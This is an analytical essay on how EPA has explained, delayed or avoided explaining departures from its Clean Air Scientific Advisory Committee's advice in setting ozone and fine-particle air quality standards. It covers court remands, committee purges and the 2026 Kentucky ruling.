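Congress could make the duty more useful when committee members disagree, without giving each member a veto. It could require EPA to identify the specific point in dispute, say which view it accepts, and answer the best evidence for the other. In 2020, EPA would have had to respond directly to the studies of exposure below 12 µg/m³. If it thought income or smoking confounded their results, for example, it would have had to say so and cite the evidence. EPA could have relied on the members who favoured a standard of 12 µg/m³ only if they had been equally specific.

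A court might have required something similar under the ordinary test of rationality, but none has ruled on the decision. Several groups challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, which put the cases on hold in early 2021 while the new administration reviewed the rule. The cases were still on hold in June 2026.

### The 2024 fine-particle standard: agreement on direction, not on level

The committee that advised on the next revision agreed that an annual standard of 12 µg/m³ was too high. A majority favored 8 to 10 µg/m³, and a minority favored 10 to 11. EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) lowered the standard to 9.

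EPA therefore had to explain why it had changed its mind since 2020 and why it had chosen 9. To explain the change, it relied on science and on CASAC's unanimous view. The new evidence included "accountability studies", which examine whether people's health improves after pollution falls. The Administrator also gave weight to studies that estimated exposure with hybrid models, which combine monitor readings with other data such as satellite measurements. He acknowledged that he weighed the older evidence differently from his predecessor.

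The choice of 9 µg/m³ involved more policy judgement. EPA said, fairly, that CASAC's majority and minority had "weighed the studies in different ways", and further argument might not have settled their disagreement. Industry groups pointed to a passage in the rule that seemed to favour the minority. In it, EPA said that a standard 15% to 18% above the averages in the key studies would generally keep people's exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. The lowest study average was 9.3 µg/m³, which implied a standard of 10.7 to 11.0 µg/m³.

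A standard above the study averages can still have this effect because it applies at the most polluted monitors, and most people in an area breathe cleaner air than those monitors measure. EPA answered that even people in the most polluted places should breathe air below 9.3 µg/m³. This is a policy reason because it concerns who should be protected, but EPA tied it to a particular number in the evidence. The D.C. Circuit found this reason permissible in *Kentucky*. The West Virginia Attorney General (2026) and other state officials have since asked the Supreme Court to review that decision.

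EPA left the 24-hour PM2.5 standard unchanged in the same rule. The challengers in *Kentucky* attacked only the annual standard, so the court did not examine EPA's reasons for keeping the 24-hour standard.

### How the four explanations compare

| Standard | CASAC's advice | EPA's main reason | Did EPA answer in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 primary ozone: 0.070 ppm | Scientific range of 0.060 to 0.070; policy advice to go below 0.070 | Few children would have repeated harmful exposures | Yes on the policy advice; indirectly on the finding of harm at 0.070 |
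| 2015 secondary ozone: 0.070 ppm over eight hours | Seasonal limit of 7 to 15 ppm-hours in any one year; about 10 to reduce leaf injury | Damage over several years matters more; evidence on leaves too uncertain | Yes on the tree studies; no on single bad seasons or leaf injury |
| 2020 annual PM2.5: kept at 12 µg/m³ | No consensus | Uncertainty in the population studies | Adopted one group's doubts; answered the other group only in general terms |
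| 2024 annual PM2.5: 9 µg/m³ | Unanimous that 12 was too high; majority for 8 to 10, minority for 10 to 11 | New studies, and protection for people in the most polluted places | Yes, with science on the need for change and mostly policy on the level |

EPA cited uncertainty as a reason for both the 2015 secondary ozone standard and the 2020 decision on fine particles, but its explanations differed greatly in quality. For the cottonwood and aspen studies, EPA said what was wrong with each one and how this affected the number, and CASAC could have checked both points. For leaf injury, EPA said only that the evidence was too uncertain to choose a level. The 2020 explanation falls in between, because EPA described its doubts about the population studies but did not apply them to the particular results at issue in half the argument.

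It is harder to say whether *Mississippi* improved EPA's explanations. In 2015 the agency gave a target for tree growth, which it had not done in 2008, and discussed CASAC's plant studies in detail, but it repeated its old mistake on leaf injury. The 2024 explanation was fuller than the 2020 one, but EPA had an easier task because it was following the committee's majority and had new studies to cite. Of the four decisions, only the two from 2015 led to a ruling on how well EPA had answered CASAC advice it did not follow.

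## What a remand achieves and whether the duty changes decisions

When the D.C. Circuit finds that EPA has explained an air quality standard badly, it can cancel the standard (vacatur) or return it to EPA for a better explanation or a new decision (remand). Since 2006 it has remanded four standards on which EPA had departed from CASAC's advice, but left all four in force. After successful challenges by states and health groups, one of these limits remained for almost four years and another for more than seven.

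### Why the court leaves a weak standard in force

In 2009 the court gave two reasons for leaving the annual PM2.5 limit of 15 µg/m³ in place, and EPA (2012) later quoted them in a brief. First, EPA's failure to explain itself was "in principle a curable defect", so the agency might still find a good reason for keeping the limit. Second, cancelling a limit that may be too weak would "sacrifice such protection as it now provides". If a court struck down a limit of 15 because it perhaps should be 13, states would have to meet only the previous limit, or none, until EPA wrote another.

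The second reason applies only when the standard may be too weak. If an industry group shows that EPA has not justified a strict limit, leaving that limit in force makes companies pay for pollution cuts that the law may not require.

Remand without vacatur also makes it easier for an agency to keep its decision. *Run Over by American Trucking Part I* (Oren 1999) explains that the agency can issue a supplementary statement, usually after another round of public comment, instead of starting a new rulemaking. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration did this after the D.C. Circuit questioned its rule for preventing machines from starting up during maintenance. The agency reinterpreted its statute and kept the same rule.

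EPA did much the same with ozone. In 1999 the court told it to consider whether ground-level ozone protects people by blocking ultraviolet light. Three years and eight months later, in January 2003, EPA left the limit unchanged. It said the evidence was too uncertain to justify a weaker standard and that any effect was probably very small.

### From the 2009 remand to a limit of 12 µg/m³

EPA had already begun its next review of the particle standards when the court ruled in February 2009, and it decided to answer the court as part of that review. This was sensible because a new defence of the 2006 standard would have relied on outdated evidence. Hundreds of new population studies had appeared, and researchers had followed the Southern California children in Gauderman's study for longer. But the decision tied the correction of a few specific errors to a review of every particle standard.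 In early 2011 EPA held meetings about coarse particles, mainly with farming interests.

EPA first planned to finish by April 2011, then by July 2011, and missed both dates. That November three groups returned to the D.C. Circuit. In their *Petition by American Lung Association, Environmental Defense Fund, and National Parks Conservation Association* (2011), they asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order compelling an agency to act. They wanted a proposal by February 2012 and a final rule by September. Quoting an earlier ruling, they argued that delay had made the defective standard "for all practical purposes, the accepted one".

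The groups also estimated the harm from the delay. By their reading of EPA's figures for 15 urban areas, an annual limit of 12 µg/m³ and a daily limit of 25 would save more than 5,000 lives a year compared with the 2006 limits. Their figure overstates that harm, because states take years to meet a new standard and because EPA eventually adopted only the annual limit of 12, keeping the daily limit at 35.

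EPA answered in January 2012 that a delay of two years and nine months was not "egregious", as mandamus requires. It noted that no statute sets a deadline for responding to a remand, and said it expected to finish in June 2013. The groups had cited a ruling that agencies should normally act within "weeks or months, not years", but EPA could cite others in which the court had tolerated delays of about three years.

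EPA's duty to review standards every five years finally bound it to a date, because anyone can sue in federal district court if EPA misses that deadline. Eleven states and two of the groups sued in February 2012. According to Earthjustice's *Groups Seek Faster Schedule for EPA Soot Rule*, EPA admitted missing the October 2011 deadline and asked for until August 2013.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2012), Judge Robert Wilkins gave EPA less than a week to sign a proposal, though he soon extended the deadline to June 14. He also ordered Gina McCarthy, then head of EPA's air office, to answer questions in court about the August 2013 date. The parties settled the rest of the case, and the court's *Consent Decree* (2012) required a final rule by December 14, 2012.

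EPA signed the rule that day and lowered the annual limit to 12 µg/m³, within the range CASAC had endorsed, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Finalizes Updated PM2.5 NAAQS* (2013). Manufacturers and power companies sued, but the court upheld the limit, as the Environmental Defense Fund's *U.S. Court of Appeals upholds standard to reduce soot, protect public health* reports.

EPA took three years and ten months after the 2009 ruling to replace the limit. The remand may not be why EPA chose the new number, because by 2012 it had a new Administrator, new evidence and new advice, and it had to review the limit anyway. But the ruling probably made it harder to keep the limit at 15, since EPA would have had to address the studies it had failed to address before.

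The visibility remand changed less. In the 2012 rule, EPA chose a target for haze, decided that the existing 24-hour limit was enough to meet it, and declined to adopt the separate standard CASAC wanted.

### The ozone secondary standard after two remands

EPA tried to correct its 2008 ozone standards before any court had ruled on them. According to EPA's *Integrated Review Plan for the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2024), the agency announced in September 2009 that it would reconsider them. In January 2010 it proposed a seasonal secondary standard and a primary standard of 0.060 to 0.070 ppm, the range CASAC had recommended. But in September 2011 it withdrew the reconsideration and moved the work into its next regular review. Several parties challenged the withdrawal, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed their petitions because EPA had taken no final action.

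The court remanded the secondary standard in July 2013 and its October 2015 replacement in August 2019. In December 2020 EPA kept the standard unchanged. Challengers sued again, and the court put their cases on hold after EPA said in October 2021 that it would reconsider.

CASAC found in November 2022 that the evidence supported a stronger secondary standard, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for Ozone* (2026). In August 2023 EPA replaced the reconsideration with a full new review. The challengers then revived their case, but in February 2024 the court granted EPA's unopposed request to remand the 2020 decision without vacating it, so the court never ruled on EPA's reasons.

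The new review was still at an early stage in July 2025, when EPA's *Overview of Ozone (O3) Air Quality in the United States* (2025) described the data the agency was gathering for future review documents. In November 2026 EPA was still judging the Detroit area against the 2015 standards, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finds Detroit area met 2015 ozone standards by 2024 deadline* (2026). In the more than thirteen years since the first remand, EPA has lowered the eight-hour limit once and has not adopted a seasonal limit.

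An earlier remand on sulphur dioxide took almost as long. In 1998 the court sent back EPA's refusal to set a short-term limit. According to Oren, EPA had accepted that brief bursts of the gas significantly affected people with asthma but had not explained why this was not a public health problem. EPA adopted a one-hour limit in 2010.

EPA can also be late in carrying out a standard that survives in court. It normally has two years to identify the areas that fail a new limit. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that EPA had missed this deadline for the 2024 PM2.5 standard, according to SEJ's *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules* (2026). The limit already affects permits for large new pollution sources, according to the National Law Review's *EPA's Lower PM2.5 NAAQS Survives D.C. Circuit Review* (2026). But the stricter permit rules for failing areas don't apply until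 EPA identifies those areas.

### How often EPA has departed from the advice

The table lists the main NAAQS decisions since 2006. It counts the majority's view as CASAC's advice when members disagreed, and it lists parts of a rule separately if EPA responded differently to the advice on each.

| Decision | CASAC's advice | EPA's choice | Departure? | Main kind of reason | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
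| PM2.5 annual, 2006 | 13–14 µg/m³ | Kept 15 | Yes | Scientific doubt | Remanded, 2009 |
| PM2.5 visibility, 2006 | Midday limit of 20–30 µg/m³ | Same as primary | Yes | Comparison of counties | Remanded, 2009 |
| Ozone primary, 2008 | 0.060–0.070 ppm | 0.075 ppm | Yes | Scientific doubt and policy | Upheld, 2013 |
| Ozone secondary, 2008 | Seasonal limit of 7–15 ppm-hours | Same as primary | Yes | Comparison of counties; doubt | Remanded, 2013 |
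| Lead, 2008 | At most 0.2 µg/m³, monthly average | 0.15 µg/m³, three-month average | Averaging time only | Science and policy | Upheld, 2010 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, 2010 | One-hour limit of at most 100 ppb | 100 ppb | No | Science and margin of safety | Upheld, 2012 |
| Sulphur dioxide, 2010 | One-hour limit within 50–150 ppb | 75 ppb | No | Science and margin of safety | Upheld, 2012 |
| Carbon monoxide, 2011 | Could keep limits, but preferred lower | Kept limits | Unclear | Scientific doubt | Upheld, 2014 |
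| Acid rain (secondary), 2012 | Agreed evidence was insufficient | No new standard | No | Scientific doubt | Upheld, 2014 |
| PM2.5 annual, 2012 | 11–13 µg/m³ | 12 µg/m³ | No | New science | Upheld, 2014 |
| PM2.5 visibility, 2012 | Separate standard | Kept 24-hour limit | Yes | Existing limit met target | No ruling |
| Ozone primary, 2015 | 0.060–0.070 ppm; policy advice to go below 0.070 | 0.070 ppm | Policy advice only | Exposure estimates and policy | Upheld, 2019 |
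| Ozone secondary, 2015 | 7–15 ppm-hours in any year | Eight-hour limit; target of 17 over three years | Yes | Science and policy | Remanded, 2019 |
| Lead, 2016; nitrogen dioxide, 2018; sulphur dioxide, 2019 | Keep limits | Kept limits | No | Little reason to change | No ruling |
| PM2.5 annual, 2020 | No agreement | Kept 12 µg/m³ | No common advice | Scientific doubt | On hold |
| Ozone, 2020 | Keep limits | Kept limits | No | Existing limits adequate | Returned to EPA, 2024 |
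| PM2.5 annual, 2024 | 8–10 µg/m³ | 9 µg/m³ | No | Science and policy | Upheld, 2026 |
| PM2.5 daily, 2024 | 25–30 µg/m³ | Kept 35 | Yes | Annual limit also lowers peaks | Not challenged |
| Sulphur, nitrogen and particles (secondary), 2024 | New sulphur limit; tighter nitrogen and particle limits | New sulphur limit only | In part | Scientific doubt | Upheld, 2026 |

In its 2026 ruling on the last of these, the court decided whether EPA had violated the Endangered Species Act (Guillén, 2026, *Trump admin wins defense of Biden-era EPA air rule*), so it did not test EPA's answer to CASAC.

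In seven entries, EPA clearly departed from CASAC's advice, each time by choosing weaker protection. The court ruled on five of those decisions and remanded four. It remanded none of the other decisions it reviewed.

That difference is large, but there are too few cases to measure how much the departures themselves mattered. The four remands came from only three lawsuits. Three of the remands concerned secondary standards, where EPA had often failed to say how much protection it was aiming for. Of the clear departures on primary standards, the court remanded one and upheld one. EPA might also have lost some of these cases, including the one over fine particles, even without a special duty to explain.

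None of the clear departures in the table was stricter than CASAC's advice, so the table does not show how the court would treat one that was.

### Decisions changed before anyone sues

An Administrator might follow CASAC because a departure would be hard to defend. Such a decision would appear in the table as ordinary agreement. The next limits EPA set after the 2009 ruling, for nitrogen dioxide, sulphur dioxide and annual PM2.5, fit this explanation because they were all consistent with the committee's advice.

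But a new administration had also taken over in 2009, and it may have wanted stricter limits anyway. Even Stephen Johnson, who had rejected CASAC's advice on fine particles and ozone, cut the lead limit by 90% in October 2008, to a level below the maximum the committee had recommended. The court had not yet ruled on either of his earlier departures. In 2024, EPA kept the daily PM2.5 limit at 35 despite the risk of another remand.

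Better evidence would be a draft or memorandum in which officials advised an Administrator against a departure because they could not explain it. Johnson's 2008 draft of the ozone secondary standard comes fairly close, because until the White House objected, it included the separate standard CASAC wanted. The draft suggests that the advice influenced him at first, but it does not show whether the science persuaded him or he was worried about a lawsuit.

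### What researchers have found

Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990) examined science advisers at EPA and the Food and Drug Administration. She argued that advisers, besides supplying facts, negotiate with the agency over where science ends and policy begins, and that their advice is most useful when both accept that boundary. This suggests that much of CASAC's influence comes while EPA's staff are revising their assessments, before the Administrator has a decision to explain. Case studies such as hers can show how this happens, but not how often it changes a standard.

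Wendy Wagner wrote *Science in Regulation* (2013) for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure. She praised EPA's air quality reviews for separating the scientific assessment from the policy options and exposing both to outside review. Her study is good evidence that EPA's process is unusually open, but she did not measure whether CASAC's advice led to different limits.

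Elizabeth Fisher, Pasky Pascual and Wagner came closer to answering that question in *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* in 2015. They read the court rulings on scientific challenges to air quality standards and found that judges had become more rigorous as EPA's methods improved. They suggested the courts were a "necessary irritant" that encouraged better analysis. They called their findings preliminary and thought the air quality standards were probably a best case. EPA may also have improved its methods partly for reasons unrelated to the courts.

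In *To the Chevron Station* (1990), Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott studied remands across the federal government and found that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of remanded cases. That rate makes a remand worth seeking, though agencies often reached much the same result, as EPA did on visibility.

A duty to explain can also change how officials describe a decision without changing the decision. Wagner argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) that agencies have an incentive to present policy choices as science, partly because courts defer to their technical expertise. Oren quotes an example from Carol Browner, the Administrator who set the 1997 standards. When she proposed them in December 1996, she said the real question was "one of judgment", but three months later she defended the proposal by saying "it is a question of science".

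### Does searching review slow EPA down?

Some legal scholars argue that strict judicial review "ossifies" rulemaking, because agencies spend years preparing for lawsuits or avoid changing rules at all. Oren expected the D.C. Circuit's 1999 ruling to slow revisions that were already rare; the 1997 changes to the ozone and particle standards were only the second since 1971. EPA made a similar argument against the mandamus petition in 2012, quoting an earlier ruling that an overly hasty timetable "would ill serve the public interest" because the new rule had to survive another lawsuit.

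But EPA said it missed its 2009 schedule mainly because it needed time to prepare the scientific and policy assessments, take them through repeated reviews by CASAC and the public, and revise them. That work was part of the five-year review, and EPA would have had to do it even without a remand. Explaining a departure from CASAC's advice is a small part of the review.

EPA also worked faster once a judge set a date. It had said it needed a year after the proposal to finish the PM2.5 rule. Under the consent decree it finished in six months, and the rule survived a legal challenge. EPA had already done much of the preparation, so other rules might take longer, but in this case it was able to reason carefully on a much tighter deadline.

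Broader evidence for ossification is mixed. Jason and Susan Yackee found little support for it in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, a 2012 study of Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990. Many of those rules were probably simpler than a NAAQS, so the study does not rule out a serious problem at EPA.

Rigorous court review also has uneven benefits. After losing in court, EPA set targets for haze and tree growth but still set none for leaf injury.

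A court could reduce the delay by setting a deadline when it remands a standard. In 2011 the American Lung Association and the other groups asked the D.C. Circuit to set fixed dates and keep supervising EPA until it met them. EPA objected that deadlines would take staff away from other rules that protect health. That concern is valid, but a deadline would take less staff time if the court asked EPA only to respond to the errors it had found and left the rest to the five-year review.

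## How EPA can avoid the duty to explain

EPA owes an explanation only when it proposes or issues a standard that differs from CASAC's advice. An Administrator can avoid the duty by appointing advisers who will recommend what he wants, by leaving a rule unfinished, or by asking a court to cancel a rule instead of writing a new one. Administrations of both parties have replaced the committee, and the Obama and Biden administrations each stopped partway through reconsidering an ozone standard. In November 2025, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel a rule, and the court refused.

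### The grant bar and the lost panels

The Clean Air Act reserves three of CASAC's seven seats for particular kinds of members but otherwise lets the Administrator choose who serves. It does not say when the Administrator may dismiss a member.

In October 2017 Administrator Scott Pruitt barred scientists from serving on EPA's advisory committees while they held EPA research grants. He said members had received about $77 million in grants over three years and could not be fully independent of the agency. Critics replied that EPA funds many of the leading researchers on air pollution, and that Pruitt had not similarly barred people who worked for the companies EPA regulates.

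In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), the D.C. Circuit held that EPA's bar on grant-holders serving on its advisory committees was arbitrary. Federal ethics rules let them serve and EPA had long appointed them, but the agency had not explained why it changed its policy. A federal judge in New York had reached a similar conclusion two months earlier, in a case that the Natural Resources Defense Council filed. In a third case, the First Circuit let a challenge proceed under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires agencies to keep their committees fairly balanced and to protect them from inappropriate influence by the officials who appoint them.

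So EPA could not change who was eligible to advise it without giving reasons. But the D.C. Circuit did not rule until April 2020, after CASAC had given its advice on fine particles and ozone.

By then EPA had also removed most of the committee's specialist help. In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, then acting Administrator, disbanded the particle panel and told the seven CASAC members to review the ozone standards without a panel. EPA wanted to finish both reviews by the end of 2020. The Act requires EPA to have the seven-member committee but doesn't require it to appoint panels.

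Three of CASAC's own members asked for the ozone panel back that December, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In April 2019 the chair, risk consultant Tony Cox, wrote to Wheeler about the particle review. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members’ Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026) cites his letter as an admission that the committee lacked the expertise to judge whether the standards were adequate. CASAC's final ozone report, in February 2020, recommended no change to the primary standard but again urged EPA to restore the panel.

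Wheeler kept to his deadline. That April, he told Cox that EPA would not address many of the committee's "more substantial or cross-cutting" comments on the ozone science assessment in that review.

The disbanded particle panel met anyway, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, and sent EPA its recommendations. It advised an annual limit of 8 to 10 µg/m³, the range that a majority of the statutory committee supported in the next review. But EPA must explain a departure only from the statutory committee's recommendations, so it could treat the panel's report as an ordinary public comment.

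### The dismissals of 2021 and 2025

In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA Administrator, dismissed every member of CASAC and of the agency's broader Science Advisory Board. He said he was returning to a fair and transparent way of choosing members, and EPA cited the grant bar and the loss of the expert panels among the problems it wanted to correct. EPA (2020) had reappointed Cox and James Boylan for three more years from October 1, 2020, so Regan ended their new terms after six months.

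In *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee*, the National Association of Scholars (not the National Academy of Sciences) said Regan's removal of the statistician Stanley Young from the Science Advisory Board had "little precedent and dubious legality". The association says it has ties to both Young and Cox, so it is not neutral. Young and Cox sued, arguing in part that the new committees were not fairly balanced, but in February 2022 a federal judge refused to halt the committees' work.

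The ozone reviews suggest how much the choice of advisers can matter. The committee that Cox chaired recommended keeping the primary standard at 0.070 ppm. Regan's committee, which again had an ozone panel, approved the same 2020 science assessment in November 2022, but in June 2023 a majority of its members recommended 0.055 to 0.060 ppm. They thought EPA's staff had relied too heavily on chamber experiments and too little on population studies and evidence on children and outdoor workers.

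The two committees had different specialist support as well as different members, so one cannot attribute the whole gap to the members' politics. EPA's staff recommended 0.070 under both administrations, but an Administrator who wanted to keep that limit would have had nothing to explain in 2020 and a great deal in 2023.

President Trump's appointees dismissed all the members again in January 2025. EPA said it was reversing the "politicization" of the two boards under the previous administration. The seats then stayed empty for more than a year.

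EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) announced the new committee on March 9, with terms that run to 2028. Cox returned as chair. Katherine Kistler works for a steel company, and Sidney Marlborough works for a maker of carbon black. Sabine Lange works for Texas's environmental agency, and Fotios-Christos Kafantaris works for Indiana's. Young, who runs a consultancy, and Brian Joondeph, a Colorado eye doctor, fill the remaining seats.

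Lee Zeldin, who became Administrator in 2025, said the committee would provide "rigorous, independent" advice and that a second member from a state agency would give the states a stronger voice. The Environmental Protection Network, an organisation of former EPA staff and appointees, replied that CASAC is a committee of experts and should not represent interested groups. The Act does reserve one seat for someone representing state agencies, so Congress evidently wanted some of that perspective. But Texas's agency and the state of Indiana are among those asking the Supreme Court to overturn the 2024 PM2.5 standard, so Lange and Kafantaris may have to advise on a standard that their employer or its state is fighting in court.

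Joondeph's appointment shows how little the reserved seats constrain an Administrator. The Act requires a physician but allows one of any specialty, so Joondeph, an ophthalmologist, qualifies. For fifty years the seat went to lung doctors, heart doctors and others who had studied the effects of air pollution, according to Joselow (2026). EPA's announcement did not say which of the seven members fills the seat reserved for a member of the National Academy of Sciences.

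The new committee held its first public meeting on July 22, 2026. Reilly and Guillén expected it to work on the reviews of lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides. Before the meeting, the Environmental Protection Network, the Union of Concerned Scientists and former CASAC members asked EPA to appoint an expert panel for each pollutant under review.

Some of the dismissed scientists have formed a rival body, the Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group. Borst (2026) reported in *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* that the group intends to do the same work as CASAC. Like the particle panel's report, its recommendations will not trigger the duty to explain.

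No court has reversed the 2021 or 2025 dismissals of committee members. EPA had to defend a general rule about who could serve because of the advisory-committee law, but that law has done much less to limit whom an Administrator removes or appoints.

The law firm Foley Hoag warned in *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) that repeated purges might lead judges to doubt the committee's objectivity. Courts could then give its advice less weight. The D.C. Circuit upheld the 2008 primary ozone standard even though EPA had departed from CASAC's advice, so the firm overstated the case when it once called agreement with the committee both necessary and sufficient for a standard to survive in court.

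Judges already seem to notice who is on the committee. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2024 PM2.5 standard in *Kentucky*, it observed that one member who had earlier supported 12 µg/m³ changed position after seeing the new evidence. A change of mind by someone who served in both reviews is better evidence that the science has changed than a change of members is. If a future committee reverses its predecessor's advice, challengers will probably ask whether anything besides the membership has changed.

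### Leaving a rule unfinished

The Act requires EPA to give its reasons in both the proposed and the final rule, but a court can normally review only the final rule. If EPA proposes a standard that CASAC supports and then drops the proposal, a court may have nothing to review.

EPA avoided the duty to explain with the stricter primary ozone standard that Administrator Lisa Jackson proposed in January 2010, in line with CASAC's advice. On September 2, 2011, President Obama announced that he had asked her to withdraw the draft final rule. He cited the need to reduce regulatory burdens and uncertainty while the economy recovered, and noted that EPA was already updating the science for a review due in 2013.

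Jackson could not lawfully have cited the economy as a reason for choosing a level, but she had not chosen one. The D.C. Circuit could not review the withdrawal because it was not a final action, so no judge decided whether the economy was a legitimate reason to stop.

*Kentucky* later cast more doubt on that reason by barring EPA from considering costs even when deciding whether to revise a standard. That might help someone challenge a formal decision not to revise a standard, but it would not have given the court jurisdiction over an abandoned draft.

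The reconsideration also delayed a ruling on the 2008 standards. The court had put the original lawsuits on hold at EPA's request, and it set a briefing schedule only after the withdrawal. It heard argument in November 2012, more than four and a half years after EPA issued the standards. Because the 2008 decision was still a final rule, EPA eventually had to defend it, and the agency lost on the secondary standard.

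Regan's EPA also stopped a reconsideration before reaching a decision. In August 2023, two months after a majority of CASAC recommended the lower range, it folded its reconsideration of the 2020 ozone decision into a new review. EPA (2024) said the Administrator had considered the advice carefully and wanted the standards to reflect the most current science.

That was a reasonable response to a committee that thought EPA had neglected important evidence. But it meant Regan never had to accept the recommended range or explain why he rejected it. The review was unfinished when the Trump administration dismissed the committee, and Zeldin's appointees will now advise on it. If they recommend 0.070 and EPA keeps that limit, the agency will argue that it has followed its advisers.

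EPA can also keep courts from reviewing an existing explanation by promising to reconsider the decision. It has obtained nine successive orders, under both the Biden and Trump administrations, that have kept the lawsuits over its 2020 particle decision on hold for more than five years.

The five-year deadline is the main protection against this kind of delay, because someone can sue to enforce it, as the states and health groups did over fine particles in 2012. But the deadline falls only twice a decade, and a suit cannot make the Administrator accept the number CASAC recommends.

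### Asking a court to cancel the 2024 particle standard

The D.C. Circuit heard the challenges to the 2024 PM2.5 standard in December 2024, while the Biden administration was still defending it. Two months later Zeldin asked the judges to pause the case while EPA reviewed the rule. The court agreed and extended the pause three times. EPA said in two of its requests that it intended to replace the rule.

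In November 2025 EPA changed course and asked the court to vacate the standard. It now agreed with industry that it had exceeded its authority by revising the standard without a "thorough review" and had acted unreasonably by ignoring costs. It said its earlier statements had only described possible next steps, and it called any future rulemaking "irrelevant".

Vacatur would have removed the limit of 9 µg/m³ and probably restored the previous one of 12. To make the same change by rulemaking, EPA would have had to publish a proposal, summarise CASAC's advice, answer public comments and defend the result in court. In its latest advice, the committee unanimously found 12 too high, so EPA would also have had to explain why it disagreed. EPA could not have obtained more favourable advice that month because CASAC had no members.

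According to Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, the request fits a pattern in which the Trump administration avoids notice-and-comment rulemaking by asking courts to cancel its predecessor's policies.

The attempt failed partly because other parties still defended the standard. A group of states and several health and environmental organisations had joined the case on EPA's side in 2024. They opposed vacatur, and the health groups asked the judges to end the pause and decide the case. EPA agreed that the court should rule on the merits, but asked it to hold the standard unlawful. On June 26, 2026, the court upheld the standard.

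The judges gave EPA's new position little weight. They decide for themselves what a statute authorises, so they did not have to accept the agency's concession that it had broken the law. To assess whether the standard was reasonable, they examined the reasons EPA had published in 2024 and deferred to the Administrator who had made the decision. The court's reliance on the published record thus kept EPA's lawyers from undoing the standard, much as it had kept them from saving the 2006 particle standards with new arguments.

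By contrast, nobody objected when EPA asked the same court to remand the 2020 ozone decision, so the court granted the request without ruling on the agency's reasons. The standard stayed in force, so less was at stake than in a vacatur, but the order shows that a court's review of EPA's reasons can depend on whether a party insists on a ruling.

### Revisions between the five-year reviews

The court's other main holding in *Kentucky* lets EPA revise a standard early without the thorough review that the Act requires every five years. The ruling protected the 2024 standard, but it may make that standard easier for Zeldin to replace.

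The argument depended on two provisions. Since 1970, the Act has allowed EPA to revise a standard "in the same manner as promulgated". In 1977, Congress added a requirement to complete a thorough review every five years, followed by a sentence that lets the Administrator "review and revise criteria or promulgate new standards earlier or more frequently".

Industry, the challenging states and EPA argued that the 1977 provision was now the only source of EPA's power to revise. They read the second sentence as changing when EPA could act but not how much work it had to do first. Otherwise, they said, EPA could avoid the more demanding process by revising early.

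The D.C. Circuit thought the 1970 power had survived. It noted that Congress had used the word "thorough" in the first sentence but not the second. It also thought the five-year review was meant to keep EPA from falling behind the science, and that requiring a full review before every early change would slow the agency. In the 2024 revision, EPA had updated the science assessment with studies likely to affect the fine-particle standards instead of reviewing everything again.

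The court noted that an early revision must still protect health with an adequate margin of safety, that EPA must still explain the revision rationally, and that revising early does not excuse EPA from the next five-year review. The court also noted that commenters can object if EPA omits important studies. Industry had done so during the rulemaking but did not pursue the objection in court.

That review may already be late for fine particles. EPA conceded that it had not conducted a thorough review before the 2024 rule. If the last thorough review ended with the December 2020 decision, the next was due by the end of 2025.

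Brittany Pemberton (2026), a lawyer at Bracewell, pointed out that the ruling helps the current EPA by letting it reconsider the 2024 standard through "a shorthand version" of the usual process.

### Whether EPA must consult CASAC first

The ruling leaves CASAC's role in an early revision unclear. The Act requires the committee to complete a review and recommend changes every five years, but does not expressly require EPA to wait for new advice before acting early. The question did not arise in *Kentucky* because CASAC had reviewed the new evidence.

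If EPA proposed next year to raise the annual PM2.5 limit from 9 back to 12 µg/m³ without consulting the committee, it could argue that the committee had made no recommendation on the proposal, so there was no departure to explain.

Section 307(d)(3) would probably require EPA to answer the earlier advice. It covers "any pertinent" findings and recommendations by CASAC, and makes no exception for advice from a finished review or from members who have left. Advice that 12 µg/m³ does not adequately protect health is plainly pertinent to a proposal to return to 12. EPA might reply that new studies had superseded that advice, but that reply would be an explanation, which a court could check.

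This reading would not guarantee that a committee saw the new evidence, though. Challengers could argue that revising a standard "in the same manner as promulgated" now includes consulting CASAC, but that argument is weaker because Congress wrote those words seven years before it created the committee.

Skipping CASAC would still be risky. In *Kentucky* the court listed the committee's unanimous advice among the reasons EPA had adequately explained its change of position since 2020. An Administrator who reversed the standard without any advice would have to rely entirely on his own account of the science. Zeldin could defend a reversal more easily if he first asked the committee he appointed and it agreed with him.

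Even then, EPA would have to do more than cite its advisers. A court could ask what had changed since 2024, whether the new evidence supported the decision, and why the earlier committee's concerns no longer applied. The independent group could submit detailed objections as public comments, and EPA must answer significant ones. The group would lack CASAC's special status, but judges could still compare its criticisms with EPA's replies.

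### The petitions to the Supreme Court

On August 28, 2026, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review *Kentucky* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule*, 2026). The business coalition included miners and manufacturers (Chemnick, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*, 2026).

The Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* asks the Supreme Court to decide whether an early revision requires a thorough review, and whether EPA may consider cost and feasibility when deciding to undertake one. The states argue that the D.C. Circuit has given "changing policy views" too much influence over the standards. They also note that no other appeals court can reconsider the question, because the Act sends all such cases to the D.C. Circuit.

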